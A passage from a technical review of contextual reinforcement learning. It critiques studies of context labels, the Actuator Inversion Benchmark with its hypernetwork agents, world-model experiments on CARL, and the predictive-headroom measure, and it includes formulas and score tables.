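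The method needs much more context information than SPARC does. The agent must know the true context during testing, and the training system must supply derivatives as well as values. Chapman and colleagues obtained the derivatives from the tasks' equations, which are rarely available for a real machine in contact with sand or mud. In their experiments with complex robots, only the goal changed, so they did not test the method on a walking robot with a heavier body or a slippery floor. Abrupt changes are also a problem, because a derivative measured just before a wheel starts to slip is of little use for predicting what happens afterwards.

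The comparison with ordinary training has a weakness too. Those agents also received the context as an input, but it stayed constant during training, so they had no chance to learn what a change in it meant before the test. Some of their poor results may therefore come from the changed input rather than the new environment. Testing an agent that did not receive the context would have helped to measure this effect on the tasks where only the physics changed.

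### Labels that carry no information

Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) tested this danger in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*. They trained agents on cart-pole with several pole lengths and gave them the true context plus up to 100 extra numbers that had no effect on the simulation. The extra numbers were all 1 during training and all 0 during testing.

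A little arithmetic shows why this can matter. When the context is simply appended to the state, each unit in the network's first layer adds up its weighted inputs and a constant b. If the extra inputs are d₁ to d_k with weights v₁ to v_k, they contribute

b + v₁d₁ + … + v_k d_k.

In training, every extra input d is 1, so only the total b + v₁ + … + v_k affects the result, and nothing pushes the individual weights v towards zero. In the test, every d is 0, so the unit's total is just b. With 100 extra inputs, each with a weight of 0.05, the total drops by 5 even though the cart and pole are the same.

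One irrelevant input made little difference, but agents with the appended context got much worse as more were added. So did agents with cGate, the network from the 2022 CARL paper that multiplies state and context features. The *Decision Adapter*, designed by Beukman and colleagues, stayed fairly stable. It uses a hypernetwork, which outputs another network's weights, to generate a small module from the context. This module adjusts how the policy processes the state. With 100 irrelevant inputs, the Decision Adapter did better than the appended-context agent with 20. Results were similar for a simulated four-legged robot with varying mass. Both experiments used 16 training runs per agent.

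The hypernetwork also receives the irrelevant inputs, so it could still learn to depend on them. One possible reason for the design's stability is that the state features also bypass the module, so a badly adjusted module doesn't cut them off. The paper doesn't test this explanation with irrelevant inputs.

To test whether the change in the labels caused the damage, Beukman and colleagues also drew the extra numbers at random each episode from the same distribution in training and test. When the numbers averaged 1, the three designs performed about equally well on cart-pole. When they averaged 0, adding 100 of them still badly hurt the appended-context and cGate agents, and some Decision Adapter runs failed too. So a shift in meaningless labels is enough to make an agent fail, but a large number of these labels can also disrupt learning without any shift.

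Even a relevant label can hurt performance if its test values are far from those seen in training. In another cart-pole experiment, agents were trained with one pole mass and tested with others. When the researchers scaled the label so that test values reached about 100 times the training value, the appended-context agent failed to generalise and the Decision Adapter did worse than a blind agent. Both did much better with a different scale and the same training mass. This makes it more plausible that unfamiliar label values contributed to the Oracle's failures with unusual cars.

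True context labels can speed up learning even where a blind policy, which doesn't receive them, would eventually be good enough. On cart-pole with varied pole lengths and no irrelevant inputs, a blind agent eventually generalised about as well as the agents given the context. However, it needed more than 600,000 steps to average 400 points, while the appended-context, cGate and Decision Adapter agents needed fewer than 100,000. In a simpler task where positive and negative contexts required opposite actions, the blind agent failed completely, but it did nearly as well as the others when every context was positive.

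Beukman and colleagues assume that the true context is available at test time, but they also measured the effect of errors by adding random noise to every context feature of agents trained on clean labels. The Decision Adapter outperformed the blind agent until the noise had a standard deviation equivalent to about 3 metres of pole length, half the length of the longest pole in training. The appended-context agent was more sensitive to the noise. Random noise is a fairly mild test because it is as likely to be too high as too low. On a real robot, the error could be the same in every episode, for example if a sensor always read too high or a mechanic replaced a part without updating the robot's settings.

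## Reversed controls: the Actuator Inversion Benchmark

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Zero-Shot Actuator Inversion* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which a hidden feature can reverse the effect of the agent's actions, as happens when a robot's motor is connected backwards. (An actuator is a motor or other device that turns a command into movement.) The paper's everyday example is a colleague's laptop whose trackpad scrolls the opposite way. An agent that misjudges a pole's length will usually push a little too hard or too softly, but one that is wrong about how its motor is wired may push in the wrong direction. The May 2026 revision, retitled *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, added tasks that swap two controls.

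### When one policy is enough

Suppose a cart is three units to the right of a target, and each push normally moves it one unit. If the hidden feature is the cart's mass, a heavy cart may need more pushes, but the agent should push left in every context. If the hidden feature reverses the controls, an agent that always pushes left reaches the target in three steps in the normal context but never reaches it in the reversed one. As in Biedenkapp's two-context example, choosing at random doesn't solve the problem.

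When its first push moves the cart the wrong way, an agent with memory switches direction and reaches the target in five steps instead of three.

Benad and colleagues call contexts *overlapping* if one blind policy without memory can do well in all of them, and *non-overlapping* if every such policy loses a significant amount somewhere. Formally, let J_c(π) be the return of policy π in context c, rescaled by fixed bounds for the task, and let π*_c be the best policy for that context. The contexts are non-overlapping if there is some ε > 0 such that every memoryless blind policy π satisfies

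max over c of [J_c(π*_c) − J_c(π)] ≥ ε.

Taken literally, this definition would make almost every family non-overlapping, because even a small change in gravity usually changes the best action slightly, so a blind policy loses some reward. Benad and colleagues describe the definition as conceptual. They label the tasks partly by whether the controls conflict and partly by how well blind agents did in practice.

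They also prove a limit on what a blind policy can earn when the controls may be reversed. A blind policy's return with reversed controls equals the return of its mirror image, which takes the opposite action everywhere, with normal controls. If a policy and its mirror image can never earn more than 2Δ between them, no blind policy without memory can average more than Δ over the two contexts. The limit is strict when an agent has to reach a goal, because a policy and its mirror image can't both head towards it. It is looser when an agent can earn rewards without complete success. On cart-pole with reversible controls, the blind agent averaged 644 points out of 1,000, but it averaged only 16 out of 100 on a task where it had to push a point mass to a goal.

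### What leaves the training range

The main results cover 14 tasks, nine non-overlapping and five overlapping. For each task, Benad and colleagues drew 20 contexts for each of the training, in-range and out-of-range sets. They trained every agent with ten seeds and ran ten episodes per context, so each score for one task and one set of contexts is based on 2,000 episodes. The table shows the ranges for four tasks.

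| Task | Controls, in all three sets | Other features in training | Other features out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | normal or reversed | mass 0.5–1.5 | 0.1–0.5 or 1.5–2.0 |
| Cart-pole | normal or reversed | pole length 0.3–0.85 | 0.1–0.3 or 0.85–2.0 |
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | normal or reversed | arm length 0.8–1.2 | 0.4–0.8 or 1.2–1.6 |
| Walker, a two-legged robot | normal | gravity 4.9–14.7, motor strength 0.5–1.5 | gravity 1.0–4.9 or 14.7–19.6, strength 0.1–0.5 or 1.5–2.0 |

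In eight of the nine non-overlapping tasks, training includes both versions of the controls, so only the mass or a length takes unfamiliar values in testing. The out-of-range score therefore measures whether the agent can still recognise and handle a familiar reversal when, for example, the pole is longer than any in training, not whether it can cope with a kind of control change it has never encountered.

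Researchers could test that with the same robots. A two-jointed arm has eight possible control schemes, because its two controls can be swapped or not and each can be normal or reversed. The benchmark's arm tasks use only two of the eight at a time. An agent that trained on six and then worked with the other two would have learned something more general about rewired controls.

The ninth non-overlapping task has no on-off switch. The agent has to keep a number x near zero, and its action a changes x at the rate

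c₁a + c₂a².

Both coefficients range from −5 to 5 in training and have magnitudes between 5 and 10 in the out-of-range test. The sign of c₁ determines which direction the agent should push, and c₂ can limit how hard it should push. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 5, an action of −0.1 lowers x at a rate of 0.05, but an action of −1 raises it at a rate of 4. Benad and colleagues call this task weakly non-overlapping because the coefficients vary continuously.

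In the five overlapping tasks, both features leave their training ranges at once, which probably explains why scores fall further there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best agent overall scored 0.84 in training on both groups of tasks. Out of range, it scored 0.73 on the non-overlapping tasks and 0.59 on the overlapping ones. Some of these contexts may also be much harder for any agent, such as a walker with a tenth of its normal motor strength in twice normal gravity. The scale uses the same bounds in every context, so unlike an optimality gap, it doesn't correct for differences in difficulty.

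### The scores

Benad and colleagues compared several kinds of agent. Amago has memory and learns from reward alone. The appended-context agent and the Decision Adapter from Beukman and colleagues both receive the true feature values alongside the state, and the Decision Adapter feeds those values to a hypernetwork. The three DMA ("dynamics model-aligned") agents infer the context by learning to predict how the state will change. DMA appends its estimate to the state, DMA\* makes the estimate more stable, and DMA\*-SH adds a shared hypernetwork to DMA\*.

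The first three score columns each pool the training, in-range and out-of-range contexts, and the last covers only out-of-range contexts. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

| Agent | Source of context | Overlapping | Non-overlapping | All tasks | All tasks, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
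| Amago | memory | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Appended context | true values | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Decision Adapter | true values | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| DMA | inferred | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| DMA\* | inferred | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| DMA\*-SH | inferred | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The blind agent matched the agent with the true context appended on overlapping tasks, but scored little more than half as high on non-overlapping ones. These two labels are only approximate. In one overlapping task, a walking robot from Gymnasium, Amago's return was 3,924 and the blind agent's was 2,811, so memory seems to have helped there, though Amago's larger network may also have contributed.

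The May abstract reports an advantage for DMA\*-SH of 58.1% over domain randomisation and 11.5% over the appended-context agent. These percentages use the out-of-range scores (0.68 against 0.43 and 0.61). With the pooled scores, the gains are 51.9% and 8.2%. The February abstract reported larger gains of 111.8% and 16.1%, but only for held-out tasks with reversed controls. The closest figures in the May revision are 97.3% and 14.1%, for all non-overlapping tasks out of range.

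Pooling also hides that every agent scored almost the same on new contexts from the training ranges as on the 20 contexts it had trained on, so the in-range test adds little. DMA\*-SH led the Decision Adapter by 0.03 both on the training contexts and out of range, so it had learned the training contexts better but lost just as much out of range. Its lead over the appended-context agent grew only from 0.05 on the training contexts to 0.07 out of range.

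### How the shared hypernetwork works

DMA\*-SH turns recent experience into actions in five steps:

1. The agent keeps a window of recent transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the resulting change in state. The window holds 24 transitions in the simplest tasks and 128 in the others.
2. An encoder reads a random fifth of the window and compresses it into eight numbers, z. During training, it blanks out each state, action and change with a probability of 40%, so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them.
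3. A hypernetwork turns z into ω, the weights of a small module called an adapter.
4. A dynamics model containing the adapter predicts the next change in state. The squared prediction error trains the encoder, the hypernetwork and the dynamics model together.
5. The policy and the network that estimates future reward each contain an adapter with the same weights ω. Reward-based training adjusts the rest of these two networks, but not the encoder or the hypernetwork.

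When training starts, the window already contains transitions from random actions in the same context. If test episodes start the same way, the agent has some evidence about its controls before its first scored step.

The adapter modifies the policy's internal features x before the policy chooses an action. In a simplified version without the adapter's nonlinear layer, the result is

x + W(z)x,

where the hypernetwork computes W from z. With one feature, W = 0 leaves x unchanged and W = −2 turns it into −x. The same policy can therefore produce opposite actions when the hypernetwork changes one weight.

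Benad and colleagues argue that reward is a poor signal for learning this switch, because a wrong guess about the controls can ruin an episode, which makes early rewards rare or misleading. Prediction error, by contrast, is available at every step. When they let the policy's reward-based training change the shared hypernetwork, returns fell almost to zero on the non-overlapping tasks they tried. Performance also fell when the policy, the reward estimate and the dynamics model each had a separate hypernetwork.

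They also prove that a network with the context appended to its inputs can't exactly represent some functions that a hypernetwork can, such as the product of a state and a context. The proof assumes standard rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and a context that varies continuously. It doesn't apply to a true label that is always 1 or −1. Write [y]₊ for the output of a rectified unit with input y. For any state s between −2 and 2, four such units give

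[s − (1 − c)]₊ − [−s − (1 − c)]₊ − [s − (1 + c)]₊ + [−s − (1 + c)]₊,

which equals s when c = 1 and −s when c = −1. An agent that receives the true label can therefore represent the reversal exactly with a very small network, so this theorem doesn't explain why the appended-context agent scored lower. It is more relevant to agents that infer the context, because their estimates vary continuously.

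Another explanation also has limited support. Some methods pull their context estimates towards a bell curve centred on zero, and Benad and colleagues argue that this suits reversals badly because zero corresponds to neither version of the controls. One such method, VariBAD, struggled on two non-overlapping tasks, but it also used a different learning algorithm. Adding a similar pull to DMA barely changed its score on non-overlapping tasks, which was 0.73 with the pull and 0.72 without it.

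### Why the true context is not an upper bound

The best possible policy that is given the context is at least as good as the best policy that has to infer it, because a policy can always ignore an input. However, a benchmark score measures the policy that a particular algorithm found with a particular network and limited training. An agent with true labels may have learned a worse policy than one without them, as the Oracle apparently did with unusual racing cars.

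DMA\*-SH doesn't receive labels, but it also differs from the appended-context agent in its network and its additional training signal. The other agents help to separate these effects. Plain DMA and the appended-context agent both append context to the state and use the same reinforcement learning algorithm. They differ mainly in that DMA infers the context, while the appended-context agent receives it. They scored 0.72 and 0.73, with overlapping margins of error, so having to infer the context made little difference to the score. Stabilising DMA's context estimate raised its score to 0.75, and adding the shared hypernetwork raised it to 0.79.

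The Decision Adapter receives true labels, and its adapters have much the same design as those in DMA\*-SH. It scored 0.76, halfway between the appended-context agent and DMA\*-SH. Having a hypernetwork can't alone explain the remaining 0.03, which may come from training the hypernetwork on predictions, sharing it between networks, or the form of the estimate z. Feeding the true context into DMA\*-SH's shared hypernetwork instead of z would show how much the labels themselves matter.

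The form of z could be important out of range. DMA\*-SH rescales its eight numbers so that they always lie between 0 and 1, whereas a true label can be far larger than any in training. The longest pole in the cart-pole test is more than twice as long as the longest in training. These are the average returns on cart-pole, out of 1,000:

| Agent | Training contexts | Out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Appended context | 929 | 731 |
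| Decision Adapter | 934 | 808 |
| DMA\*-SH | 972 | about 957 |

Both agents with true labels lost far more than DMA\*-SH, but unfamiliar label values don't always cause such a drop. On the task with two coefficients, the appended-context agent fell from 180 to 126, while the Decision Adapter, which received the same labels, fell only from 183 to 172.

On other tasks, appending the true context worked best. In the ball-and-cup game, the appended-context agent averaged 821 out of range, compared with 719 for DMA\*-SH. With a running robot whose controls could be reversed, DMA\*-SH did better on the training contexts (484 against 437) but worse out of range (252 against 279, with slightly overlapping margins of error). DMA\*-SH still has the higher pooled score on that task.

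How the settings were chosen may also have favoured DMA\*-SH. Benad and colleagues used standard settings for the reinforcement learning algorithm shared by all the agents except Amago. But they chose how much of the encoder's input to blank out, and how to rescale it, by comparing scores on six of the benchmark's tasks, including scores in the out-of-range contexts. DMA\*-SH leads the Decision Adapter by only 0.03, so even a modest benefit would matter.

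*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) reports a related result with other simulated robots. When the dynamics changed severely, its method, which receives no physical parameters, outperformed methods that explicitly estimate them. Those methods used estimates rather than the true values, so the comparison doesn't show how well an agent given the true values would have done.

### What the agent's estimate contains

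DMA\*-SH never receives the true context, but Benad and colleagues used it to check what z had captured by measuring the mutual information between the two. On the four tasks they examined, z contained less information about the context in DMA\*-SH than in DMA or DMA\*, yet DMA\*-SH earned higher returns.

This makes sense because some features matter more than others. Suppose the controls can be normal or reversed and the mass can take four values, all equally likely. Identifying the full context takes three bits of information, one for the controls and two for the mass. If the agent should push the same way whatever the mass, it needs only the bit about the controls. An estimate with both bits about the mass but none about the controls contains twice as much information but doesn't help the agent choose how to push.

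With the true labels, researchers can measure the two parts separately. If S is the state of the controls and U is the other feature, such as mass, then

I(z; S, U) = I(z; S) + I(z; U | S).

The first term on the right is the information about the controls, and the second is any further information about the other feature. In the three tasks where Benad and colleagues tracked both during training, the agent learned about the controls first. With the point mass, returns reached their maximum as the information about the controls levelled off, and learning about mass later brought no further gain. With the two-jointed arm, returns kept rising as the agent learned more about arm length, which strongly affects how the arm moves. DMA\*-SH therefore doesn't discard the other feature in every task.

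Benad and colleagues also measured how much z varies across all the windows and contexts, and found that it varied least in DMA\*-SH. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the noise in the policy's training updates is at most a constant plus a multiple of this variation. The total mixes three things:

- random differences between windows from the same context
- differences caused by mass or length
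- the separation between normal and reversed controls

Reducing the random differences should help, but reducing the separation could make the two versions harder to tell apart. An estimate that never changes has no variation, but it is worthless. Dividing the total variation into these two parts requires labels, though calculating the total does not.

Cosine similarity has the same ambiguity. Benad and colleagues averaged the estimate z for each context and compared the averages by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They published the comparisons for six point-mass contexts, which combine three masses with normal and reversed controls. In DMA\*-SH, contexts with the same controls had a cosine of 1.00 whatever the mass, and contexts with different controls had cosines of 0.14 to 0.23. The estimate barely distinguished the masses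 but still separated normal from reversed controls.

They interpret a higher average cosine as a sign of a more concentrated representation. Across all pairs of these six contexts, including each context paired with itself, the average is about 0.10 in plain DMA and 0.59 in DMA\*-SH. Contexts with the same controls already averaged 0.96 in plain DMA, so nearly all the increase comes from pairs with opposite controls, whose average rose from about −0.76 to 0.18. That change isn't obviously useful, and the overall average alone doesn't distinguish it from representations of different masses becoming more similar.

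These measurements don't establish that discarding information about mass caused the higher returns, because DMA\*-SH differs from the other agents in several ways. Benad and colleagues prove that an idealised estimate, which replaces z with its average for normal or reversed controls and so removes all other information, lowers the theoretical limit on noise in the policy's training updates, provided the other constants stay the same. Researchers could test the explanation by training policies with this estimate, because the simulator supplies the true state of the controls. If the explanation is right, returns should stay the same or improve with the point mass and fall with the two-jointed arm, where the length matters.

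## Whether a benchmark leaves anything to infer: predictive headroom

An agent has an obvious reason to identify its context when its controls are reversed, but not necessarily when gravity or friction changes. If an agent that infers its context scores no higher than a blind one, its inference may be poor, or knowing the context may not help on that benchmark. This ambiguity affects a series of experiments with *world models*, which are learned models of an environment that predict the results of each action.

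Most of these experiments use Dreamer, an algorithm that trains a world model on real experience, then trains a policy on sequences that the model predicts. The model's memory is a recurrent state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. A blind Dreamer agent never receives the context, but it can still gather information about it during an episode.

### Giving a world model the true context

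Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, compared four versions of Dreamer on two CARL tasks, CartPole and Walker. One version trained only in the default context. The other three trained on 100 contexts, and differed in what they received:

- The blind version received no label.
- The second version had the true context appended to its observations, so its world model had to remember the label while predicting ahead.
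- The third, called the cRSSM, fed the true context directly into the recurrent state, the predictions and the policy.

In both tasks, gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 in training and from 0.98 to 19.6 in the tests. CartPole's pole length ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 in training and from 0.1 to 1 in the tests. Walker's motor strength ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and from 0.1 to 2 in the tests. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than a random policy, and 1 means it matched a specialist trained in the nearest available context. The table shows results over ten training runs with both features varying. "Mixed" tests have one feature inside its training range and one outside.

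| Agent | CartPole from images: inside, mixed, outside | Walker from its state: inside, mixed, outside |
|---|---|---|
| Default context only | 0.90, 0.21, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.60, 0.52 |
| Blind | 1.00, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.97, 0.84, 0.76 |
| Context appended | 1.00, 0.78, 0.26 | 0.97, 0.83, 0.73 |
| cRSSM | 1.00, 0.83, 0.33 | 0.98, 0.82, 0.68 |

Inside the training ranges, the label made almost no difference. When CartPole agents received the state instead of images, the label made little difference inside or outside those ranges. Even the agent trained on a single cart-pole scored 0.945 with both features out of range, which left little room for improvement.

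The label did help when CartPole agents saw images, even though every image already showed the pole's length. With only pole length varying, the out-of-range score rose from 0.17 for the blind agent to 0.37 for the cRSSM. The label seems to have helped the cRSSM extrapolate. In reconstructed images of a pole of length 1, the model with the appended label drew the longest pole it had seen in training, while the cRSSM added extra pixels to the top.

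The cRSSM had the best score in every kind of test when results were pooled over both tasks, and *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) cites it as generalising better than the alternatives. On Walker alone, however, the blind agent did best when both features were out of range, while the cRSSM led when only one feature varied, by 0.81 to 0.76 for gravity and 0.67 to 0.57 for motor strength.

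On Walker with state observations, the cRSSM's lead over the blind agent also shrank with training. Inside the training ranges, it scored 0.88 against 0.72 after 100,000 steps and 0.98 against 0.97 after 500,000. This fits Beukman and colleagues' finding on cart-pole that true labels mainly sped up learning. With images, however, the cRSSM was slightly behind the blind agent at 100,000 steps.

### Replacing the label with an estimate

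In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) instead gave Dreamer an estimate of the context. Their encoder turns recent experience into eight numbers and learns by predicting the next observation, much like the later encoder in the Actuator Inversion Benchmark.

They used Walker and the ball-and-cup game, where string length ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in training and from 0.03 to 0.6 in the tests. Inside the training ranges, every agent again did well, scoring 0.92 to 0.95 on ball-and-cup and 0.94 to 0.97 on Walker. The table shows the scores outside those ranges. The blind agent's scores are calculated from the percentage gains in the paper.

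| Agent | Ball-and-cup, state | Ball-and-cup, images | Walker, state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| True context appended | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| True context throughout (cRSSM) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Inferred context | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The paper's largest gain, 96.4%, is the rise from 0.14 to 0.27 on ball-and-cup images. A randomly chosen run of the inferring agent beat a randomly chosen blind run somewhat more than 60% of the time, a much weaker advantage than one would expect from a 96.4% gain. On Walker with images, the agent with the true context appended scored slightly higher than the inferring agent, 0.78 to 0.76.

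The variant of the inferring agent also differs between tasks. The ball-and-cup variant has a training term that the Walker variant lacks. On a four-legged robot, the best variant, which feeds its estimate into the whole world model, scored 0.39, compared with 0.22 for the blind agent and 0.32 for the better agent with true labels. Someone facing a new task would have to choose a variant before seeing any test scores.

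Röder and colleagues acknowledge that the blind agent's recurrent state gradually collects evidence about the context, such as the ball swinging faster under stronger gravity. They argue that the state is too small to keep enough of this evidence because it must also track the motion and the noise. Their proof of this bottleneck works only if the uncertainty about the context exceeds a limit on the state's capacity. That condition probably isn't met with two context features and 512 recurrent units, so the proof doesn't explain the blind agent's low scores.

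### Failures that no label would fix

A model can fail in a new context even when it has all the information it needs. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) distinguish *behavioural context*, the rules for how the environment responds to actions, from *physical context*, such as a room's layout or location. They changed only the physical context. In their grid world, a step forward always moves the agent one cell unless something blocks it.

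Two kinds of world-model agent, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, trained in one room for 100,000 steps with six seeds each. Their models were then frozen and tested on single-step prediction in other rooms. Both models' prediction errors grew in the new rooms when the input was global coordinates, but stayed much more stable when it was distances to the nearest obstacles. Inputs that combined the two gave intermediate results.

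The other rooms also had different layouts, so Mesbah and Wu ran a cleaner test by moving the training room 26 or 39 cells sideways without changing anything inside it. The models that used coordinates still had larger prediction errors, though Mesbah and Wu did not measure returns. In this test, the coordinates already identify which copy of the room the agent is in, so a context label would add no information. The models fail because they were trained on only about a twelfth of the scaled coordinate range. Distances avoid this problem by design, so Mesbah and Wu treat them as an optimistic reference.

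### Measuring what the state leaves out

Comparing agents' scores doesn't separate how much information their inputs lack from how well they use the information they have. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) measure the missing information directly, as how much the context reveals about the next state beyond what the current state and action reveal.

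They score a forecast by its *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Write T_c(s′ | s, a) for the probability of next state s′ in context c. A predictor that knows c can do no better than forecast T_c. The best blind predictor has to average over every context that could have produced the same state and action:

T̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c d(c | s, a) T_c(s′ | s, a).

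Here d(c | s, a) is the share of visits to that state and action that came from context c. The *predictive headroom* is the blind predictor's average loss minus the informed predictor's:

headroom = E[ln T_c(s′ | s, a) − ln T̄(s′ | s, a)] = I(c; s′ | s, a).

The last term is the mutual information between the context and the next state, given the current state and action. Its unit is the *nat*, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

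Suppose there are two equally likely contexts, and a push moves a cart with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A blind predictor says 0.5 and has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. A predictor that knows the context has an average loss of

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325,

so revealing the context is worth 0.368 nats.

Suppose the first context tends to leave the cart on the left side of the track, and a cart on the left is in the first context 95% of the time. The blind predictor can use the cart's position to forecast 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and its average loss falls to 0.405. Revealing the context then lowers the loss by only 0.080 nats, although the push works as before.

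Headroom can also be small because the contexts barely differ. If the two probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, revealing the context would improve prediction by only 0.005 nats, even if the state contained no information about it.

To tell these cases apart, Smirnov and colleagues calculate two other quantities. Let J(s, a) be the value of revealing the context at one state and action, with each context weighted by how often the benchmark draws it. The *fixed reference* averages J over a fixed list of states and actions. The *matched* version averages it over those the agent visits. Neither accounts for clues in the state, so both would give 0.368 for the cart on the left. A drop from the fixed reference to the matched version means that the agent spends its time where the contexts differ less. A further drop from the matched version to the headroom means that the weights of the contexts have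 changed, usually because the state reveals the context.

### Wind, resistance and a hidden pull

Smirnov and colleagues tried this in three small environments, with 5,000 episodes of random actions in each setting. Wind and Resistance use a room that is a six-by-six grid of cells. In Wind, a hidden drift along each axis can move the agent one extra cell after each action. In Resistance, each action fails with a hidden probability between 0 and 0.9. In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point, and the agent sees the point's position and velocity.

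| Environment | Fixed reference | Matched | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

All three have low headroom, but for different reasons. In Wind, the drift pushes the agent against a wall, where more drift in the same direction has no effect. This accounts for the 29% drop from the fixed reference to the matched version. The agent's position also suggests which way the wind blows, and reweighting the contexts removes another 88%. Some of that second drop may come from uneven data. Episodes end when the agent reaches the goal in one corner, so winds that blow it there produce shorter episodes and fewer recorded steps. This imbalance can reduce headroom even if the agent's position reveals nothing about the wind.

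The contexts in Resistance never differed much. For an action that would normally change something, knowing the failure probability improves prediction by about 0.154 nats. But four of the seven actions do nothing in an empty room, and walls block some steps forward. Averaging over all actions, including those with no effect, gives the 0.062 in the table.

Attractor is the clearest case of a state that reveals its context. A single step differs a lot between corners, so the fixed reference is high, at about 73% of the maximum of ln 4 = 1.386. But the pull keeps acting in the same direction, and after ten steps from rest it has added roughly 0.22 to the speed along each axis, while noise and random actions have produced a spread of about 0.12. The sign of the velocity along each axis therefore identifies the correct side about 97% of the time, and a predictor with no memory can read that sign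 from the current state.

### Resetting the state

If evidence about the context builds up in the state, erasing that evidence should raise the headroom. Smirnov and colleagues tested this by resetting the state during episodes without changing the context.

| Reset | Wind | Attractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| Position only, every 10 steps | not reported | 0.143 |
| Full, every 10 steps | 0.411 | 0.473 |
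| Full, every 2 steps | 0.723 | not reported |

A full reset randomises position and direction in Wind, while in Attractor it randomises position and sets velocity to zero. In Attractor, resetting only the position raised headroom by 28%, while a full reset raised it by 324%, so most of the evidence about the context was evidently in the velocity. A benchmark that resets an object's position but not its velocity may therefore reveal the context it was supposed to hide.

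The resets also change which states the agent visits, so they don't isolate the effect of erasing evidence. In Wind, headroom was higher with the most frequent resets (0.723) than in the matched condition without resets (0.620). Erasing evidence would be unlikely to produce this increase alone, so part of it almost certainly comes from moving the agent away from the walls.

### Why wider ranges may not help

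A researcher who finds low headroom might respond by widening the parameter ranges. Smirnov and colleagues warn that this doesn't reliably fix either cause.

In Resistance, even varying the failure probability across the full range from 0 to 1 would raise the value of knowing it to only 0.193 nats for an action that matters, and the fixed reference to 0.078 nats. Removing the four useless actions would do far more, more than doubling the average.

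In Attractor, a stronger pull makes single steps differ more, but it also reveals the corner sooner. Doubling the pull would make the velocity about as informative after three steps as it now is after ten. In Wind, stronger drift pins the agent against a wall sooner. Measured headroom stayed low in both environments as the fixed reference rose.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the matched value is low, the benchmark needs a different kind of change or a way to send the agent to states where the change matters. If the matched value is high but the headroom is low, researchers first have to check whether some contexts are over-represented in the data. If none are, shorter episodes or more thorough resets could keep the context hidden for longer.

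### What headroom leaves out

The measurements come from three artificial environments whose exact transition probabilities are known, and the agents acted at random. A trained policy would visit different states, so researchers would have to measure headroom again with data from that policy. In Wind, for example, an agent that learns to stay away from the walls might have much more to gain from knowing the wind.

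Headroom also measures only one-step prediction, while a planner may need predictions for a long sequence of actions, including in states that are rare in the data. Because the average weights every recorded step equally, it can hide a rare step where the context decides the outcome, such as the first push with reversed controls.

Smirnov and colleagues did not train policies or compare returns. Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling to Adapt* that better prediction doesn't guarantee better control. Their world models read up to 256 recorded transitions from a new environment. More training increased the prediction accuracy gained from these transitions by 34.5 percentage points in one environment and 75.7 in another. But in the first environment, navigation success declined in the most heavily trained models even as their training loss kept falling.

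Information missing from a model's inputs can matter a great deal for control. In *LeMémoire* (Pinon, Orsini and colleagues, 2026), the base model predicts from only a few recent frames, so it has to average over the dynamics that those frames can't distinguish. Adding a memory of every transition in the current environment raised success on a block-pushing task with out-of-range dynamics from 50% to 72%. An encoder that read only the current episode achieved less than half of that gain. The full memory lasts across episodes, which the usual zero-shot protocol doesn't allow.

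### Earlier comparisons on CARL

Smirnov and colleagues cite CARL as a benchmark with randomised dynamics, but they measured nothing on it. Their result gives a reason to doubt one common reading of the CARL experiments. In both Dreamer studies, a blind world model matched a context-aware one inside the training ranges. The tasks may have left little to infer, so this match doesn't show that the context-aware design is poor or that agents never need context.

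Low headroom is only one possible explanation. CartPole's four state values reveal little about pole length, so a predictor without memory would probably have considerable headroom. The blind Dreamer agent still scored 1.00 with new pole lengths in the training range. It may have inferred the length from earlier steps, or it may not have needed it. In the overlapping contexts of *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, a single policy does well everywhere, even if knowing the context would improve predictions. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure how much the context improves predictions made from the agent's whole history, and then how much more reward the agent gets by using it.

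Headroom doesn't necessarily explain the differences outside the training ranges. It describes the best possible predictor for the data at hand, but a model tested in unfamiliar contexts may fail regardless of what its inputs contain. On ball-and-cup, the cRSSM received the exact gravity and string length but still scored lower than the agent that estimated its context, so missing information about the context can't explain the cRSSM's lower score.

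To measure headroom on CARL, researchers would also have to choose a noise level, or a prediction error small enough to ignore, and the result would depend on that choice. The three small environments don't require this choice. Many CARL simulators add no noise, so even a tiny change in gravity produces a slightly different next state. With 100 equally likely training contexts and a state that carries no information about which one applies, the headroom would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats, whether gravity varied by 50% or by a millionth of that.

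## Task generators for training language models

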